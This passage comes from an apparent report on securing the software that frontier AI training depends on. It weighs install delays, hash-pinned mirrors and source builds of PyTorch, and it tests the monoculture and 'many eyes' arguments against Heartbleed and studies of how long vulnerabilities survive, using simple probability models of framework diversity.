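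The easiest improvement is to wait before installing a new release. Both pip and uv, another popular installer, can refuse packages newer than a chosen date. Plate recommends waiting 24 to 72 hours, and even 24 hours would have avoided all four of the 2026 releases in the table. Avoiding torchtriton would have taken a longer wait, such as a week, because people could still install it on the fifth day. The date setting relies on each file's upload time, so developers who use PyTorch's own download site should check that it works there.

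Waiting to install new releases also delays real security fixes. PyPI recommends pairing the delay with a vulnerability scanner, and notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security fixes by default. That exception is sensible, but someone should still confirm that the exact version appears in a genuine advisory.

An internal mirror with fixed hashes gives every machine the same approved files, and it keeps working if PyPI is down. Someone has to maintain it, protect it from intruders and approve updates. The delay can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. If a developer updates its mirror every 30 days and accepts only packages at least a week old, a fix takes on average

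7 + 30 / 2 = 22 days

to arrive, and 37 days at worst. The mirror therefore needs a separate route for urgent fixes, with a named person who can approve one at short notice.

Building PyTorch from source removes the need to trust its build machines or PyPI's copy. The developer should start from a specific commit in the public repository, not a release archive. The developer then needs engineers to keep the build working, has to wait through a long compilation for each version, and must rebuild for every security fix. A private build also has fewer users who might notice a fault. The build still uses Nvidia's compiler and closed libraries, so the developer has to check those packages too.

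For most frontier runs, the best choice is probably a mirror with fixed hashes, a one-week wait for new releases and an exception for urgent fixes. Training containers change only every few months, so an extra week makes little difference. Building from source makes sense for a developer that maintains its own modified PyTorch, because it already does most of the work involved. Laptops and CI machines need the waiting period too, since that is where malicious packages reached OpenAI.

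## Weighing the risk of one shared framework against the benefit of many reviewers

A mirror keeps out many bad releases, but developers that approve the same PyTorch version still share any flaw in it. Security researchers call this a monoculture, after farms that plant a single crop variety and can lose it all to one disease. The usual defence of shared software is that its many users find flaws sooner. Both arguments predate PyTorch and need some adjustment to fit training software.

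### The monoculture argument and its critics

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, were writing about Microsoft Windows, which then ran on most of the world's computers. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computers that run the same software have the same vulnerabilities.
2. An attack that works on one computer therefore works on nearly all of them, and can spread from machine to machine without guessing what it will find.
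3. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns but not against this kind of attack, because the spares have the same flaw.
4. The remedy is to use several kinds of system, so that one attack can't stop them all.

They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

The second step only partly fits training software. A worm spreads by itself, but a malicious PyTorch release affects only the companies that install it, and they don't all use the same version. The third step fits well, because a backup cluster that runs the same container has the same flaw. Geer later used the engineering term "common mode failure" for this in Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, and blamed it on mutual dependence that people underestimate.

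Schneier, one of the 2003 authors, had second thoughts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), which points out that computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also takes money and expertise, and Schneier would rather have one system that experts have locked down than two that non-experts have configured. Using two systems instead of one also adds little protection, and a network that contains both is open to attacks on either.

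Other critics made similar points at the time. In a September 2003 post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Florian Weimer argued that companies should spend enough on protecting a uniform environment before paying for diversity. An analyst in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* argued that any alternative would attract attackers once it became popular. IT World Canada reported on a debate in which Microsoft's Scott Charney gave the example of Southwest Airlines, which flew only Boeing 737s so that any of its pilots or mechanics could work on any plane. The example illustrates the savings from using one model, although a serious fault in the 737 could ground the whole airline.

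### The many-eyes argument

Eric Raymond summarized the argument for having many reviewers in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux.

Raymond argues that a larger group of users runs into more of a program's bugs because each user does something slightly different with it. If the users can read the source code, one of them will probably recognise the cause. Those who send in fixes are also the ones who cared enough to learn how the program works. Many people can search at once because they need to coordinate only with whoever collects the fixes, and frequent releases keep them from wasting time on bugs that someone has already fixed.

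Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem usually isn't the one who fixes it, and that finding it is harder. Finding problems is also where the argument is weakest for training software, because Raymond was mainly describing testers who notice that something has gone wrong. If a flaw causes no visible trouble, someone has to read the code or design a test to find it, and most users do neither.

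Raymond's main evidence for Linus's law was that Linux had not collapsed under undiscovered bugs. But a system can run for years with many bugs that nobody has noticed.

### Heartbleed

A flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts web traffic, was a hard test for Linus's law. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection still worked. The sender included the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that it was correct. Someone who sent a few bytes but claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes got back whatever else was in that part of the other computer's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

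*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reports that the flaw was added to OpenSSL's code on 31 December 2011 and first released on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later. When OpenSSL announced the flaw, between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the web's top million were vulnerable.

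Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, and Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught the mistake. OpenSSL had a vast number of users but, they write, "negligible support". Ordinary users had nothing to report because their connections worked normally, and both discoveries came from security professionals.

*Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), posted on a Columbia University site two days after the Heartbleed announcement, rejected the claim that open source is inherently more secure. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* called Heartbleed a turning point for Linus's law, but still expected public code to get better review than code that only ten colleagues can see.

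Heartbleed also gives the monoculture argument some support, because it didn't affect sites that used Microsoft's web server or programs that used other encryption libraries, such as GnuTLS. Geer still preferred open source afterwards, because outsiders can learn from its failures. He wanted the build environment to be open too. By that standard, Nvidia's closed-source cuDNN is a more worrying shared component than PyTorch.

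### How long flaws survive in popular projects

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 popular open-source projects. Vulnerabilities stayed in the code for an average of 1,501 days, or about four years, before someone fixed them. The average was about two years for Chromium (the basis of Google's browser), almost five for the Linux kernel and seven for OpenSSL.

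All three have enormous numbers of users, so wide use alone doesn't ensure that flaws are found quickly. Google's paid staff may explain part of Chromium's lead. Code age probably explains some of it too, because the lifetimes of flaws were closely related to the age of a project's code.

The average lifetime of a flaw also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think projects probably add flaws at least as fast as they fix them, because the distribution of lifetimes kept the same shape. They think it less likely that the rise is good news, which it would be if projects were adding few new flaws and working through the old ones.

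Other evidence gives Linus's law more support. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that OpenBSD became less vulnerable over 22 years and Firefox over nine, although today's developers weren't necessarily writing more secure code. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) accepts that mature projects improve but argues that new code keeps adding flaws to replace the ones people fix. It also cites researchers who consider the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities "essentially unlimited in practice". PyTorch gets a lot of new code, with almost 3,000 commits in one release.

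*The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) mentions several studies in which widely used packages had more reported vulnerabilities than less popular ones. The widely used packages may have had more flaws, or more people may have been looking for them, so counting reported flaws isn't enough to tell whether the benefit of many reviewers outweighs the risk of sharing one framework.

A more recent study, Qu (2026), traced 125,183 Linux kernel bugs, including ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. It appeared as a post on an investment firm's site, titled *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, but half lasted less than about eight months. Of the bugs introduced in 2014 and found so far, 31% were found within a year. The figure for 2022 is 69%, though it will fall as people find more of that year's bugs.

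How long a bug lasted depended heavily on its type. Errors where the kernel tries to use an empty memory address, often crashing as a result, lasted 2.2 years on average. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations overlap in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years. One networking bug survived for 19 years because reproducing it meant running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes. Race conditions are also a concern in GPU kernels, which run thousands of threads at once.

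### A model of one framework and three

Some invented numbers help to separate the aims that people have in mind when they argue for or against diversity. Suppose that each framework has a 2% chance of a serious compromise in a year, and that everyone who uses a compromised framework is affected. If all developers use one framework, there is a 2% chance that all of them are affected. If they divide themselves among three independent frameworks, the chance that all three fail is

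0.02³ = 0.000008, or 0.0008%,

but the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

Splitting the reviewers among three projects might also make each one less safe. If it doubled each risk to 4%, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%.

| Arrangement | All frameworks compromised | At least one compromised | The framework a given developer uses is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
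| One framework at 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two frameworks at 2% each | 0.04% | 4.0% | 2% |
| Three frameworks at 2% each | 0.0008% | 5.9% | 2% |
| Three frameworks at 4% each | 0.0064% | 11.5% | 4% |

For a government that wants some frontier developers to keep working after an attack, the chance that every framework fails matters most. Having several frameworks is worthwhile for this purpose even if it makes review much worse, because each of the three would need a yearly risk of about 27% before the chance of losing all of them reached 2%.

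Someone who fears that a single stolen or sabotaged model could do great harm will care about the chance that at least one framework fails. Three frameworks are worse than one on that measure, even if each has as many reviewers as a single shared framework would.

The last column is the relevant one for a developer deciding for itself. That developer's risk doesn't fall when competitors choose other frameworks, and it rises if those competitors take reviewers with them. The loss of reviewers may be smaller than in the model, though, because Google pays the people who review JAX, and they wouldn't all start reviewing PyTorch if JAX disappeared.

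### Why the frameworks are not independent

The 0.0008% figure depends on the three frameworks failing independently, but real frameworks don't fail independently. PyTorch and JAX share Python, some smaller packages and, on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's driver and libraries. PyTorch can also run on TPUs through XLA, and OpenXLA keeps its own fork of Triton, so the two frameworks can share compiler code on both TPUs and Nvidia chips.

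Even a small overlap changes the result. If a twentieth of each framework's 2% risk came from a component that all three share, the chance of losing all of them would be at least

0.02 / 20 = 0.1%,

more than 100 times the original figure. The chance that at least one fails would hardly change, falling from 5.9% to about 5.7%. Three frameworks would still cut the chance of losing everything from 2% to about 0.1%, but the shared component would account for almost all of the remaining risk. Adding a fourth framework would hardly reduce it.

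Projects that share no code can also be compromised by the same attacker or contain similar mistakes. One campaign in March 2026 compromised Trivy, LiteLLM and Telnyx. Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD and Firefox developers tended to make similar security mistakes, even though OpenBSD is an operating system and Firefox is a browser. Two teams writing attention kernels from the same research paper might well overlook the same edge case.

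### Loud malware and quiet changes to the arithmetic

Having many reviewers helps most against malware that steals credentials. Scanners check new packages automatically, and any user may notice a strange connection. Some malicious releases were discovered within minutes this way. Even the xz backdoor, which its author had hidden carefully, slowed logins enough for one person to investigate. But a silent error in a matrix multiplication may leave no such sign.

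Suppose that n users are in a position to notice a flaw, and that each has a chance q of doing so in a given month. The chance that somebody notices it that month is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 10,000 users has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of them will almost certainly find it. But if only five companies run tests that could reveal a small numerical bias, and each has a 2% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. Another 10,000 ordinary users would not change that.

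Five may even be too high for a fault that appears only when tens of thousands of GPUs work together. Few companies operate at that scale, and they often use private versions of the software, so one of them could fix the fault in its own copy without realising that the public code has it too.

Automatic tools could add to human review. Qu built one that caught 92.2% of the bug-introducing commits in a test on 2024 kernel code and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. If such tools checked most of the code, dividing human reviewers among several frameworks would weaken review less. But Qu says the tool can't catch logic errors that don't show in the form of the code, and a slightly wrong constant in a kernel could easily be one.

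### Comparing a developer's options

The most direct defence against an unnoticed change in one framework is to check its results against another's. A developer could write the same small model in PyTorch and JAX, give both versions the same starting weights and data, and compare losses and gradients over a few hundred steps. This can reveal a disagreement, but the developer would need a slow, simple calculation to find out which framework was wrong.

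In the model, a perfect check would miss a flaw only if both frameworks had it, and the chance of that is at most 0.04%. Rounding makes a perfect check impossible, and a shared component could put the same error in both frameworks. Installing two frameworks also raises the chance of bringing in credential-stealing malware from 2% to about 4%, so the second framework should run on separate machines that hold no valuable credentials. The extra work is modest because the developer never has to move the real run, but somebody has to maintain the second version of the model and track down false alarms caused by its bugs.

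Paying for upstream review addresses the weakness that Heartbleed exposed. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies lessons from computer security to AI, lists bug bounties among the practices that bring scrutiny from a whole community. Bounties suit security flaws that an outsider can demonstrate, but kernel review probably needs salaries, because few people will study numerical code for months on the chance of finding a bug.

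Suppose that $1.5 million a year pays for a few specialists who halve a 2% risk, and that a compromised run costs a developer $200 million. The expected saving is

0.01 × $200 million = $2 million,

so the developer would come out ahead even if it paid the whole bill. These are guesses, and competitors would get the same benefit without paying. The PyTorch Foundation can already collect money from its members, which makes it a sensible place to share the cost. A developer that hires the reviewers itself should be open about it, because their approvals would also give it more influence over the project.

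**Slower upgrades** help mostly against loud attacks. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that someone has fixed a vulnerability within t days is about

1 − e^(−t/1501).

That is 0.5% after a week, 11% after six months and 22% after a year. A deliberate flaw might last longer than these mostly accidental ones. Some websites escaped Heartbleed because they ran a version of OpenSSL that predated the flaw, but a site that waited a year before upgrading would still have installed the flawed version.

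Geer recommends the opposite, updating so often that attackers have to keep adapting. Waiting a week, except for urgent fixes, is a compromise.

**An in-house stack** keeps outside contributors and their packages away from the code, but it gives up most outside readers and testers. The company would have to find for itself the bugs that thousands of PyTorch users would have reported for free. It would still depend on the chip maker's software and face risks from its own insiders. Building in-house makes more sense for one component at a time, where the company has specialists and a performance reason to do the work, as Meta had with NCCLX.

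Most developers would spend their money better by staying on a widely used framework, paying for specialist review of the kernels they depend on, and keeping a small second implementation to check results against. A government worried that one flaw could affect every frontier developer at once has more reason to pay for alternatives. It could start with alternatives to the components that PyTorch and JAX share, since a flaw in those could also affect a third framework built on the same Python packages and Nvidia libraries.
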